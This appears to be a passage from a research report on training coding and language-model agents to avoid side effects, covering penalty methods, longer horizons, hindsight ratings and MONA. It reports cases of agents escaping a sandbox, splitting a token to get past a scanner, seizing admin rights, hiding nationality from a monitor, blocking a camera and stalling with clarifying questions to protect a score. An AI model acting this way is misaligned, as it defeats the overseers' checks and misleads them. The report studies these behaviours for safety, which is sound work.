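Missing context explains some of the rejections. METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback, and a newcomer to scikit-learn would also get some of its conventions wrong. METR doesn't claim that the models are unable to pass review, and expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. But missing context can't explain every failure, because the agents in FrontierCode received written guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and Claude Opus 4.8 still split its warnings between two outputs.

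Orlanski and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a list of wasteful habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for human projects, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The model can therefore write tidier code but doesn't do so by default, as one would expect if training had never rewarded tidiness.

With the new instructions, GPT-5.5 wrote tidier code but fully solved only 18 of the 196 steps, down from 29. This is thin evidence that tidiness lowers the pass rate, because GPT-5.4 solved only three fewer steps, GPT-5.3 Codex solved no fewer, and the longer instructions may have distracted the models from the task. If tidiness does lower the pass rate, training on tests alone would push models away from tidy code.

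With the instructions, the models started with cleaner code, but it generally got worse at about the same rate as before (GPT-5.4 was an exception). This suggests that the models lacked the skill to keep a design sound through several rounds of changes. Training could still be the cause, because a model trained on separate tasks, each starting from someone else's code, gets no practice at building on its own earlier code.

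The differences between companies are also evidence against any simple explanation. From GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models solved more steps and their code became less tangled. That shouldn't have happened if training on tests inevitably made code worse, unless OpenAI was also grading quality. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, the share of steps in which Anthropic's models passed all the core tests rose from 57.7 to 65.8 percent, but erosion also rose slightly. If messy code were only a sign of limited skill, it should have become less common as the models improved. To separate the causes, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, grade code quality for only one, and then have both extend their own programs.

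## General penalties for side effects

Most of the fixes so far require someone to name a harm and then write a check for it. For example, a maintainer can write a criterion against splitting warnings between two outputs only after thinking of that mistake. In the late 2010s, researchers tried to avoid having to name each harm by penalizing change itself, on the theory that serious damage usually involves a large or permanent change to the world.

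### Task reward minus a measure of change

Nobody has told the robot with the box that the vase in its path matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give it the reward

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the ordinary task reward, and s′ is a baseline state, such as the room before the robot moved. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty for deviating.

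Suppose walking through the vase saves time worth 2 points, and a broken vase counts as a deviation of 0.5. Any β above 4 then makes the detour worthwhile. But a very large β could stop the agent from doing tasks that require irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If broken eggs also count as 0.5 and the omelette earns 50 points, an agent with any β between 4 and 100 will avoid the vase and still make the omelette.

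The penalty acts through the reward, as any other penalty does, so it doesn't affect the first two premises of the argument. It casts doubt on the third, because it could make the reward depend on harms that no one has listed.

### Two ways to measure change

One simple measure of side effects is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. Breaking one vase then gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone. An agent that has to do one irreversible thing would have no reason to avoid doing more.

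Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, looks at every state the agent could still reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is the average of γᴺ under the best policy for getting there, where N is the number of steps it takes. With γ = 1 and no randomness, R is 1 if the agent can get to y and 0 if it can't. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

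d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

For example, if the robot can stand in two places in a room and the vase is either intact or broken, there are four states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all four. Once the vase breaks, it can reach only two, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. Stepping around the vase incurs no penalty. With two vases there are eight states, and the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and 0.75 for breaking both.

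The measure therefore penalizes breaking two vases more than breaking one, but in this example further breakages soon add little to the penalty. Each breakage halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty is 0.999 for ten broken vases and barely higher for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps using human feedback. That would help, but it requires asking people what matters, which the method was supposed to avoid.

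Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals that aren't part of the task. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the return it could get on that goal by taking action a now and then pursuing the goal as well as possible. Its reward becomes

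R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ plays the role of β. Say the auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase and to reach the far door, and that doing nothing leaves them worth 0.9 and 0.6. Stepping through the vase changes these values to 0 and 0.7. The penalty is λ · (0.9 + 0.1)/1.5, or 0.4 if λ = 0.6. Stepping around the vase leaves the first value at 0.9 and raises the second to 0.65, which costs only 0.02.

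The auxiliary goals don't have to be about vases. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough in their small grid worlds. A crate stuck in a corner makes many different goals harder to achieve, so even a few random goals will probably include some of those.

The formula also penalizes improvements, such as getting closer to the door. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent about to be switched off can greatly improve its prospects by disabling the switch. In their test, an agent penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, as did one using relative reachability. An agent that was penalized for changes in both directions and could plan ahead left the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty can also discourage changes people want.

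### Choosing the baseline

A penalty for changing the world from its starting state gives an agent a reason to stop people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Eating the sushi would permanently change the world from its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. On a shared computer, the same penalty would encourage an agent to revert its user's edits, which OpenAI trained Codex to stop doing.

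A second option is to compare the current state with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi either way, so the agent lets it pass. But suppose a vase on the belt is about to fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent receives a penalty at every step. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

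This undoing depends on when the agent receives reward. If it earned reward for every moment the vase was intact, putting the vase back would reduce its total reward. Testing a coding agent's final patch already provides some of this protection, because an agent that undid its fix before submitting would fail the tests.

Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is then penalized once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. However, a simple comparison misses delayed damage. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The agent can find such effects by simulating the future after each choice, but this doesn't always give it a reason to prevent them. Suppose it must open a door to leave the house, and the wind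 will then knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so it gains nothing by closing the door behind it.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring side effects. If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

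### Rewarding the agent for keeping later tasks possible

People often mind side effects because they want to use the same room or computer again. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, build a reward directly on this idea. When the current task ends, the agent imagines a second task, drawn at random, that starts from whatever state the first one left behind. Nothing resets in between. The agent's bonus is

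β · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability of future task i. In a world without randomness, Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the best policy would need to finish the task. At γ = 0.99, a task that needs the vase and takes 10 steps has a value of about 0.90. If the vase is broken, its value is 0.

On its own, this bonus has the same problem with the sushi, since some future task might need the dish. So the 2020 method also compares the agent with a hypothetical reference agent that did nothing during the first task, and counts the steps of whichever is slower. A task that would have become impossible anyway then adds nothing to the bonus. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode in four small grids. For comparison, it includes a reward for being able to return to the starting state.

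| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box | Traps boxes in a two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact method ran out of memory on a three-box puzzle. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the values averaged about one side effect on that puzzle, compared with three for an ordinary agent.

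This reward can penalize damage that a reset would erase, because the imagined task starts after the real one ends. For example, deleting the only backup makes every later task that needs it impossible.

The method would be much weaker against the leaking database connection. Vᵢ measures how well the best possible policy would do on the later task, and that policy would already know about the leak and fix it first. If the fix takes 5 steps, each affected task loses about 5 percent of its value, however long the website would have been down in practice. The future-task reward therefore gives a reasonable penalty for damage that can't be repaired, but too small a penalty for damage that is easy to repair and hard to notice.

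### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbors, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red ones. The levels also contain fragile green patterns that don't affect its reward. Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects by comparing the green cells with those in a copy of the world that ran without the agent.

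With no penalty, damage to the green patterns fell by 30 to 50 percent early in training, as the agents learned to focus on their goals. The agents then kept getting better at the task without getting any safer. This fits the earlier prediction that training discourages wasted actions but otherwise tends not to reduce unpenalized damage that looks harmless.

Wainwright and Eckersley then penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. On a building task with no random elements, the strongest penalty cut the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.13, but also cut the share of the task completed from 48 to 27 percent. On other levels with "spawners", which keep producing new yellow cells, even a mild penalty led agents to destroy the yellow patterns, because the new cells counted as changes from the starting state. On a task that required only reaching an exit, the mildest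 penalty cut the success rate from 64 to 7 percent and didn't reduce the damage.

Attainable utility preservation did better. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from what the agent saw while moving at random. The table compares its agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

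| SafeLife task | Side effects relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, fewer fragile patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Building, more fragile patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |

This is the best evidence that a general penalty can work outside tiny grids, since nobody told the agent that green patterns mattered. Agents trained with the simpler cell-counting penalty did even less damage on some levels without spawners, but they usually earned no reward on levels with spawners. Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the same levels it had trained on, usually eight, and side effects tended to increase when they used more levels. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

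The penalty weight, β, is hard to set without knowing the harm in advance. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that gave the best score on a hidden measure of safe performance. A developer worried about harms they haven't listed has no such measure. The future-task experiments used a more realistic rule, choosing the highest β that still let the agent finish its task.

### Language models in the gridworlds

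*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts nine grids from the 2017 collection AI Safety Gridworlds so that language models can play them as text. Some of the grids have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which also reflects what the designer wanted.

In the side-effects grid, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the quickest push can leave the box stuck. Four models played with no training on the grids and no explanation of the rules. All four scored lower on the hidden reward than on the observed one, by 6.4 to 9.5 points out of a possible 45 or so. Çağatan and Zhao didn't run reinforcement learning on this grid, so the study doesn't show whether training would make models more or less careful with the box.

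They did train models on a grid called Absent Supervisor, which comes close to this report's question. The grid has a shortcut across a square where the observed reward deducts points only if a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always deducts them. Before training, the models did not show the gap between the two rewards that appeared later. In the unfinished run with the largest model (14 billion parameters), the observed reward rose to about 40 and the hidden reward to about 25.

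Çağatan and Zhao tried several standard fixes on this and other grids:

- Larger models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, still took the shortcut, although the gap was somewhat smaller at 14 billion.
- Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference.
- Letting the model see its last 10 moves instead of its last 2 made no difference either.
- Instructions to explore delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it.
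- A small bonus for varied output had no useful effect, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

Training worked well on a grid where the layout changes and the two rewards are identical.

Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore, since the models settle on a rewarding strategy before they find the safe one. That explanation seems incomplete. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more observed reward, so an agent that had tried both routes would still have reason to take it. On Boat Race, another of the grids, trained models shuttled between two squares instead of completing laps and earned about 22 points, while an untrained model that completed laps earned 24. More exploration can't help much when the right behavior earns barely more reward. A side-effect penalty would change what the reward measures, which none of the fixes did.

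### Penalizing unnecessary edits to code

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, observe that research on side effects in language-model agents has mostly focused on evaluation. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to such agents, but use it after training to choose among proposed actions. Code repair is an exception, because several 2026 methods train models with a penalty for changing too much, with the user's original program as the baseline.

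Models often rewrite code that already works, a problem that *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) and *PreciseCoder* both address. Both found that rewarding only correctness makes it worse. As training went on, the models in *QiMeng-PRepair* fixed more bugs but made larger edits, apparently because a big rewrite was a good way to get a correct program. Unrequested changes can therefore increase the reward.

*CROCODIL* (2026) multiplies two scores:

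R = R_sim × R_exec

R_sim is higher when the new code is closer to the original, and R_exec measures whether the new code works. A working edit with a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.9 times the reward for working code, while a working rewrite with a similarity of 0.4 earns 0.4 times that reward. Leaving the code alone earns nothing if the original fails its tests, so this reward doesn't favor inaction the way SafeLife's penalty did.

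*PreciseCoder* (2026) adds a reward for editing the right parts of the program. Before this training, the models left bug-free code unchanged 31 to 37 percent of the time. Training on unit tests lowered this to between 19 and 31 percent, and adding the new reward raised it to between 47 and 52 percent, even though training included no bug-free programs. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning can teach small edits, and that it generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of bugs than training on example fixes did.

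These rewards cover only the code, so they would miss the deleted results directory. A trainer could extend the comparison to the whole container by running a second copy without an agent and counting the files that differ. Ordinary log growth would mostly cancel out. With a penalty of 0.01 points per file, a fix that changes 3 files would earn 0.97, and one that also deletes 40 files of results would earn 0.57. Nobody would need to list the directory in advance or, as in Agent-Diff, specify which changes the task allows.

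However, group methods would distort the effect of this penalty. As with length penalties, on tasks the agent always passes, even a tiny penalty would push it hard toward the smallest change that works.

### Change and harm

A penalty based on the number of altered files treats 40 files of irreplaceable results the same as 40 temporary files. It also discourages useful work, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs, which FrontierCode 2.0 gives credit for, because it favors fixing the bug in one place. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation come closer to measuring harm because they count lost options instead of altered files. But they still don't distinguish options that somebody needs from options that nobody would ever use.

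Some harmful actions change almost nothing. Sending an email adds one message to a mailbox, but the sender can't take it back once people have read it. For this reason, Kovalenko and Redchych label tools by their consequences. In their simulated office, deleting an event and sending an email both count as destructive, and a program checks whether the agent got the user's confirmation first. Someone still has to label each tool, but that is much less work than listing everything that could go wrong with it. Kovalenko and Redchych used the labels to generate examples for the model to imitate, not as a reward for reinforcement learning.

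A general penalty also covers only the effects that appear in the modeled state. Comparing files doesn't show who read a salary list before the agent deleted it. The small shop's crashed website is outside the agent's container, so it doesn't add to the penalty. The leaking connections don't add to it either, unless the simulation includes live traffic and runs long enough for the available connections to run out.

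## Whether longer training tasks bring more harms inside

The optimistic case for longer training tasks is that early damage would lower an agent's reward later in the same episode. An agent that spends days on one project has to work with the files it broke and build on the design it rushed. If a simulation ran for three days with live traffic, the leaking database connections would take the website down before the grader looked at it, so developers wouldn't need to add a penalty for side effects. Developers already want to lengthen tasks to train agents that can take on bigger jobs, and more careful agents might be a by-product.

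### How much more a long task would catch

Suppose the share of an action's eventual harms that have surfaced after t days is t/(t + 7). The formula is invented, but its shape is plausible, with a few harms appearing at once and others taking months. Harm done at the start of an episode then has a 4.5 percent chance of surfacing within eight hours and an 81 percent chance within 30 days.

Agents don't do all their damage at the start, though. A mistake in the last hour of a month-long project has only an hour to surface. If harm is equally likely at every moment of an episode lasting T days, the average share that surfaces before the end is

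1 − (7/T) · ln(1 + T/7)

| Length of episode | Harm done at the start | Average over the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 1 day | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| 1 week | 50% | 31% |
| 30 days | 81% | 61% |

Going from eight hours to a month would still be a large improvement. But the same formula suggests that delaying the scoring would also help and take fewer resources. If the agent works for eight hours and the trainer leaves the project running for a week before scoring it, about 51 percent of the harms surface in time, compared with 31 percent for a week of work scored immediately. The wait can also be shorter than a real week, because a program can send three days' worth of visitors to a test server in a few minutes.

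In a long task, the agent has to use what it made earlier. Tests of the online shop's prices would not detect the copied price calculation, however long the trainer waited. But if the agent later has to change the tax rate in both copies, the work takes longer or goes wrong. *SlopCodeBench* measures such problems in already trained models, and training on similar tasks could make them affect the reward.

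### Harms that don't slow the agent down

The agent's later work exposes only the harms that interfere with it. If 40 percent of harms do, a month-long task would expose about 24 percent of all harms instead of 61 percent. The wiped results directory belonged to someone else's project, so the agent could work for a year without noticing the loss. Repeated dealings can bring some outside harms into the episode. An agent that collects prices from the small shop's site every day has a reason to keep the site running, unlike one that needs the prices only once.

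An agent that runs into a problem it created may also do something worse to get past it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model once had so many stuck search processes that every new command hung. It then ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out and did no harm. If it had worked, a grader that rewarded the agent for getting unstuck would have favored the attempt.

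Longer work also gives an agent more chances to do things nobody sees. The same model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and was told to post its results only to Slack. The contest rules asked for a submission on GitHub, so the agent spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and submitted there. Earlier models had given up on that part. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already copied the method. In another case, a scanner blocked the agent from using a login token, so the agent split the token into two disguised pieces and rebuilt it while its program was running. A grader that looked at one command at a time might have passed each step.

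In the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's technical report found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board that the agents had improvised. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. This suggests that the trouble comes from extra time on a problem the agent can't solve. Extra time on a task that is going well may be much safer.

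The report also describes an agent that received a positive reward for such behavior in training. The agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular "updated" time, but the page had no way to set the time. It found that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to give itself control of the machine, and changed the time directly. A higher limit on steps would have made it easier to find those rights.

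### Credit and waiting

Long episodes also make it harder to work out which action caused a bad result. With a single reward at the end, a careless deletion on the first morning gets the same multiplier as the thousands of actions that follow it. Long attempts take more compute, so the trainer has fewer of them to average over.

A developer with a budget of a million hours of agent time can run a million one-hour attempts or about 1,400 month-long ones. If half the attempts include a careless early choice that lowers a pass rate of around 80 percent by 4 points, that gap would be about 50 times the noise over a million attempts, but only about twice the noise over 1,400. The one-hour attempts might show no gap, though, because they would end before the damage appears. The developer therefore has to choose between a precise measurement that misses late harms and a noisy one that includes them.

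Success also becomes rare as tasks get longer. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested agents on chains of actions in web apps, where each step started from the state the agent had left the app in. A program checked that state at each step. Success fell as the chains got longer and was close to zero by ten steps. If an agent passed each step 60 percent of the time, it would complete a ten-step chain about 0.6 percent of the time, and a group of 16 attempts would contain a success only about 9 percent of the time. Under a pass-or-fail reward, every attempt in the other groups would score zero, so an agent trained with the group methods would learn nothing from them.

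Attempts at the same task can take very different amounts of time, and *AgentRL* (2025) reports that this imbalance wastes so much computing power that trainers need to stop waiting for the slowest attempts. *Mosaic* (2026), which deals with tasks that run over several sessions, warns that prioritizing finished attempts can bias training toward shorter ones. That could remove the evidence a long task was supposed to provide. For example, an agent that breaks a file on the first morning and spends two days repairing it finishes late, so its attempt is more likely to be left out.

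### How long training tasks are now

Training attempts already involve many steps. AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 talk about Composer, Cursor's coding model, mention attempts with hundreds of tool calls and hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens. But late harms take time to surface, and more steps don't necessarily mean more elapsed time, since a fast model can make hundreds of tool calls in an afternoon.

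A longer attempt may also cover only one small task. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), an episode can fill the model's context several times over, and the agent's files stay in place each time its message history is replaced. But the task is to fix a single issue, and the reward depends on whether the final patch passes a hidden grader. The agent has to work with a broken test setup for the rest of that attempt, but it never has to build a new feature on top of its fix.

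Several 2026 methods chain tasks together. *Marathoner* (2026) trained on 5,000 tasks written directly and 3,000 made by chaining smaller ones. If the chained tasks have little to do with one another, the agent has no more reason to revisit its earlier work than if it did them separately. *Marathoner* also gives a bonus for valuable actions in the second half of an attempt, which rewards the agent for persisting but not for taking care early on.

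*WEAVE* (2026) comes closer to what the optimistic case needs. It builds one large task from several real code changes that depend on each other, and records which tests belong to which change, so a trainer can give credit for each part instead of relying on one verdict at the end. An agent that gets the first change wrong will probably struggle with the changes that build on it.

Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CoReMem*, go further and let the repository persist. Each task starts with the code that the previous task left behind, along with a short memory note about where to look and which tests to run. For the next task, an attempt's reward is

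R = W − n, if it solves the task
R = α · f, if it doesn't

Here n is the number of steps, f is the fraction of the task's target tests that the agent made pass, α is a constant, and W is large enough that any success scores higher than any failure. A 27-billion-parameter model with the memory notes and this training solved 25.7 percent of tasks, up from 21.0 percent for the untrained model without notes, and used 17 percent fewer steps.

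Even in this setup, training doesn't penalize the agent for writing messy code. The earlier edits are already in place when the scored attempts begin, and every attempt in the group inherits the same code. If that code is messy, all the rewards drop, the baseline drops with them, and the multipliers hardly change. The agent learns to cope with messy code rather than to avoid writing it. This is the same problem as with Monday's agent and Tuesday's agent, and the penalty for each step also gives Tuesday's agent a reason to rush.

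The method does contain a possible solution. Li and colleagues measure the value of a memory note by running the next task from the same repository with and without the note and comparing the results. A developer could do the same with code, running the tax change once on the shop with the copied price calculation and once on a version with a single shared one. The difference in steps and success would be a fair estimate of the harm the copy does, and the trainer could subtract it from the reward of the attempt that made the copy. This would at least double the number of runs, and it would measure the copy's effect only on the next task, not on later ones.

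*CRONOS* (2026) covers a more radical version in robotics, where a robot in training moves from task to task with few or no resets of the scene. If the robot knocks a block under the table, it may have to do the next task without that block. Whether it learns to be more careful depends on whether the next task's reward counts toward the action that lost the block.

### Rewards from real users

Developers can also train a model on how people use the product instead of in a simulation. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training Cursor's autocomplete model, which gets more than 400 million requests a day, on which suggestions users accept and reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar method that Cursor later used for Composer. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current model, turns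 them into rewards, updates and tests the model, and can release a new version about every five hours.

In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Both measures respond to some harms that can't be seen in a disposable container. For example, a user who has just lost their photos will probably send a dissatisfied message, even if nobody wrote a test for lost photos.

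Most of that feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. On the invented delay curve, only about 0.6 percent of harms would have appeared by then. The user also has to notice the harm and connect it to the agent, and the owner of the crashed shop never sends a message. Training on this feedback also raises an ethical problem, because each harm that lowers the reward has happened to a real customer.

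A reward that penalizes damage but not delay can produce an agent that does very little work. Cursor saw signs of this when training Composer. Part of the reward came from the quality of the model's edits, and the model wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its editing rate began to fall sharply until Jackson and colleagues changed the reward. Asking first is often prudent, but here the model did it because it was safe for its score.

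Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to change as agents take on background jobs and users check in every few hours or less often. They think it will be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result. The feedback would then come after a slightly longer delay, but Cursor's rapid release schedule makes it hard to wait much longer. If Cursor waited a week to see whether an edit caused trouble, it would have released up to 33 newer versions by then, and the feedback would be about a model it had already replaced. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older model's behavior is harder and makes it easier to reinforce a habit too much.

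### Changing the score afterward

One proposal for using later results without pausing training is to score each attempt immediately with a best guess, train on that score, and revise it whenever more becomes known. Some people who discuss AI risk expect developers to do this by default, because rewards that include later results should train a model to plan further ahead.

The agent that fixed the bug and wiped the results directory got a multiplier of +0.75 because the grader missed the deletion. If the grader had caught it, the multiplier would have been about −0.19. If the owner reports the missing files a week later, the trainer needs to apply a further update, with a multiplier of about −0.94 for the actions in that attempt and +0.06 for each of the other 15 attempts in its group. This correction is approximate because the model has changed in the meantime.

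Getting a report of later harm is harder. In most training runs, the trainer has already deleted the sandbox, and nobody owned the files in it. A developer could keep a random 1 percent of sandboxes running for a week and multiply the penalty for any harm found there by 100 to account for the deleted sandboxes. This would make the average reward correct, but the group methods would limit the effect of such a large penalty, as they do with any large penalty. Live use provides better evidence, but someone still has to trace the harm to its cause, such as a crash in March to an edit in January.

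Revised scores also lengthen the incentivized episode. If consequences three months later change the update, training directly favors actions that improve what the grader will see at that point. This could lead an agent to close its database connections, but it could also lead it to keep anyone from finding out about the missing directory, since a harm that nobody discovers doesn't lower the score. Some people consider revised scores dangerous because an agent that cares about results months away has more reason to make long-range plans of its own.

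### Showing raters a simulated outcome

In the *RLHS* experiments, Kaiqu Liang and his coauthors at Princeton tried to get the benefit of hindsight without the wait. They trained chatbots to advise customers in simulations of shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. When shopping, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the full specifications of three products, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them.

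In ordinary training, a simulated customer rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation. In the new method, the customer rates it only after deciding what to buy and seeing a simulated outcome, such as the television arriving and turning out not to be 8K. A large language model played the customer and simulated the outcome. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

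The researchers scored each purchase by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $625 when the cheapest suitable television costs $500 scores 0.8. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told its customer that two of three products were 8K, but the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes correctly said that none were.

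They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return what they bought.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
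| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots were about equally popular until people learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that moving the moment of judgment can change what a model learns, even when the later moment is simulated. (The chatbots in this test learned from pairs of ranked answers, a simpler method than the reinforcement learning used in some of the other experiments.)

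Liang's team argues that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as its outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. A false promise of 8K can raise a customer's hopes, but it can't change which television the simulation delivers. This is an advantage over asking people to predict how happy they will be.

The simulation's accuracy matters more for accidental harms. The shopping simulation had a table of every product's true features, but no such table exists for the leaky patch. A simulation that leaves out the leak will show the website working normally on day three. The researchers acknowledge that a simple query may not capture complicated processes with several stages. The shopping simulation also follows only the customer, so if the chatbot's advice hurt a rival seller or a neighbor, the rater would learn about it only if somebody had included them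 in the simulation.

### Keeping the horizon short on purpose

Farquhar and colleagues think that longer horizons are part of the problem. An agent that earns reward for later results can learn to set up a bad action many steps before that action earns reward, in ways that an overseer can't recognize. Their method, MONA, therefore ignores rewards from later steps and relies on an overseer's forecasts instead.

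The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first was the programming task described earlier, in which only ordinary training led the model to write tests too simple to be useful.

The second environment involves loan applications. A language model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then approves or rejects the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The made-up data strongly rewards cheating, because the right answer always matches the applicant's nationality but matches their cash flow only 70 percent of the time. Models trained in the ordinary way quickly stopped triggering the monitor but kept using nationality, which they hid in the tone of the summary. When a Welsh and an English applicant had identical finances, the summary expressed more doubts about the English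 one. These models scored higher than any model could without knowing nationality. Models trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without that knowledge, and changing the nationality on an application did not change their decisions.

In the third, an agent on a small grid pushes blocks into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so the agent should score only once. The agent can instead leave one block in front of the camera, push the other in undetected, and then push in the first. Agents that optimized over more steps were more likely to block the camera. An agent that optimized over only one step, guided by good approval, pushed in a single block and stopped.

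The camera result complicates the optimistic case for longer tasks. Extending the horizon brought more consequences into the agent's reward, and the agent responded by disabling the sensor that was supposed to end the episode. Lengthening a task gives damage time to surface, but it also gives the agent time to interfere with whatever would reveal that damage.

For harms like the leaking connections, however, MONA removes the pressure that the optimistic case relies on. When an agent rushes a design on Tuesday and struggles with it on Thursday, ordinary training can penalize Tuesday's decision for the reward lost on Thursday. MONA can't, so it penalizes Tuesday's decision only if the overseer saw on Tuesday that the design was bad. If nobody predicts a leak, the agent doesn't learn to avoid it, even if the leak crashes the test server during the episode.

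Farquhar and colleagues accept this trade-off. Discussing *RLHS*, they agree that simulated outcomes can help with flattery, where a single misleading answer earns a good rating, but they worry about plans that take several steps. In one version of the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgment with the outcome after a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The trained model learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary, and the cheating returned. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

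Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance. AlphaGo, the program that beat Go champion Lee Sedol, once played a move that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained only on what looks good to people would be unlikely to learn such a move. Because of this expected loss in performance, they didn't recommend MONA for early 2025 systems and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

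Which approach is better seems to depend on whether the harm is an accident or part of a plan. Most of the damage by coding agents so far looks accidental, and evidence about outcomes is the best way to discover accidents nobody foresaw. Hiding a nationality or blocking a camera is a strategy that earns reward, so a longer horizon makes it more likely. Developers can compromise by giving an action credit for the next M steps, plus an overseer's judgment of the situation at the end of them. An M of a few hundred steps might let an agent learn from a broken build without learning to plan around next month's audit. Farquhar and colleagues tested different horizons only in the grid, where longer ones tended to improve performance but also led to more cheating, so the right value for a coding agent is unknown.

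### OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI is mostly trying to bring more harms into the grader's view by grading how agents work, which can be done before any damage occurs. Under its August 2026 plans, graders reward a model for correctly recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping safely when necessary. These rewards directly address the 198 unsolved tasks, because an agent that earns nothing for giving up has an incentive to keep trying riskier things.

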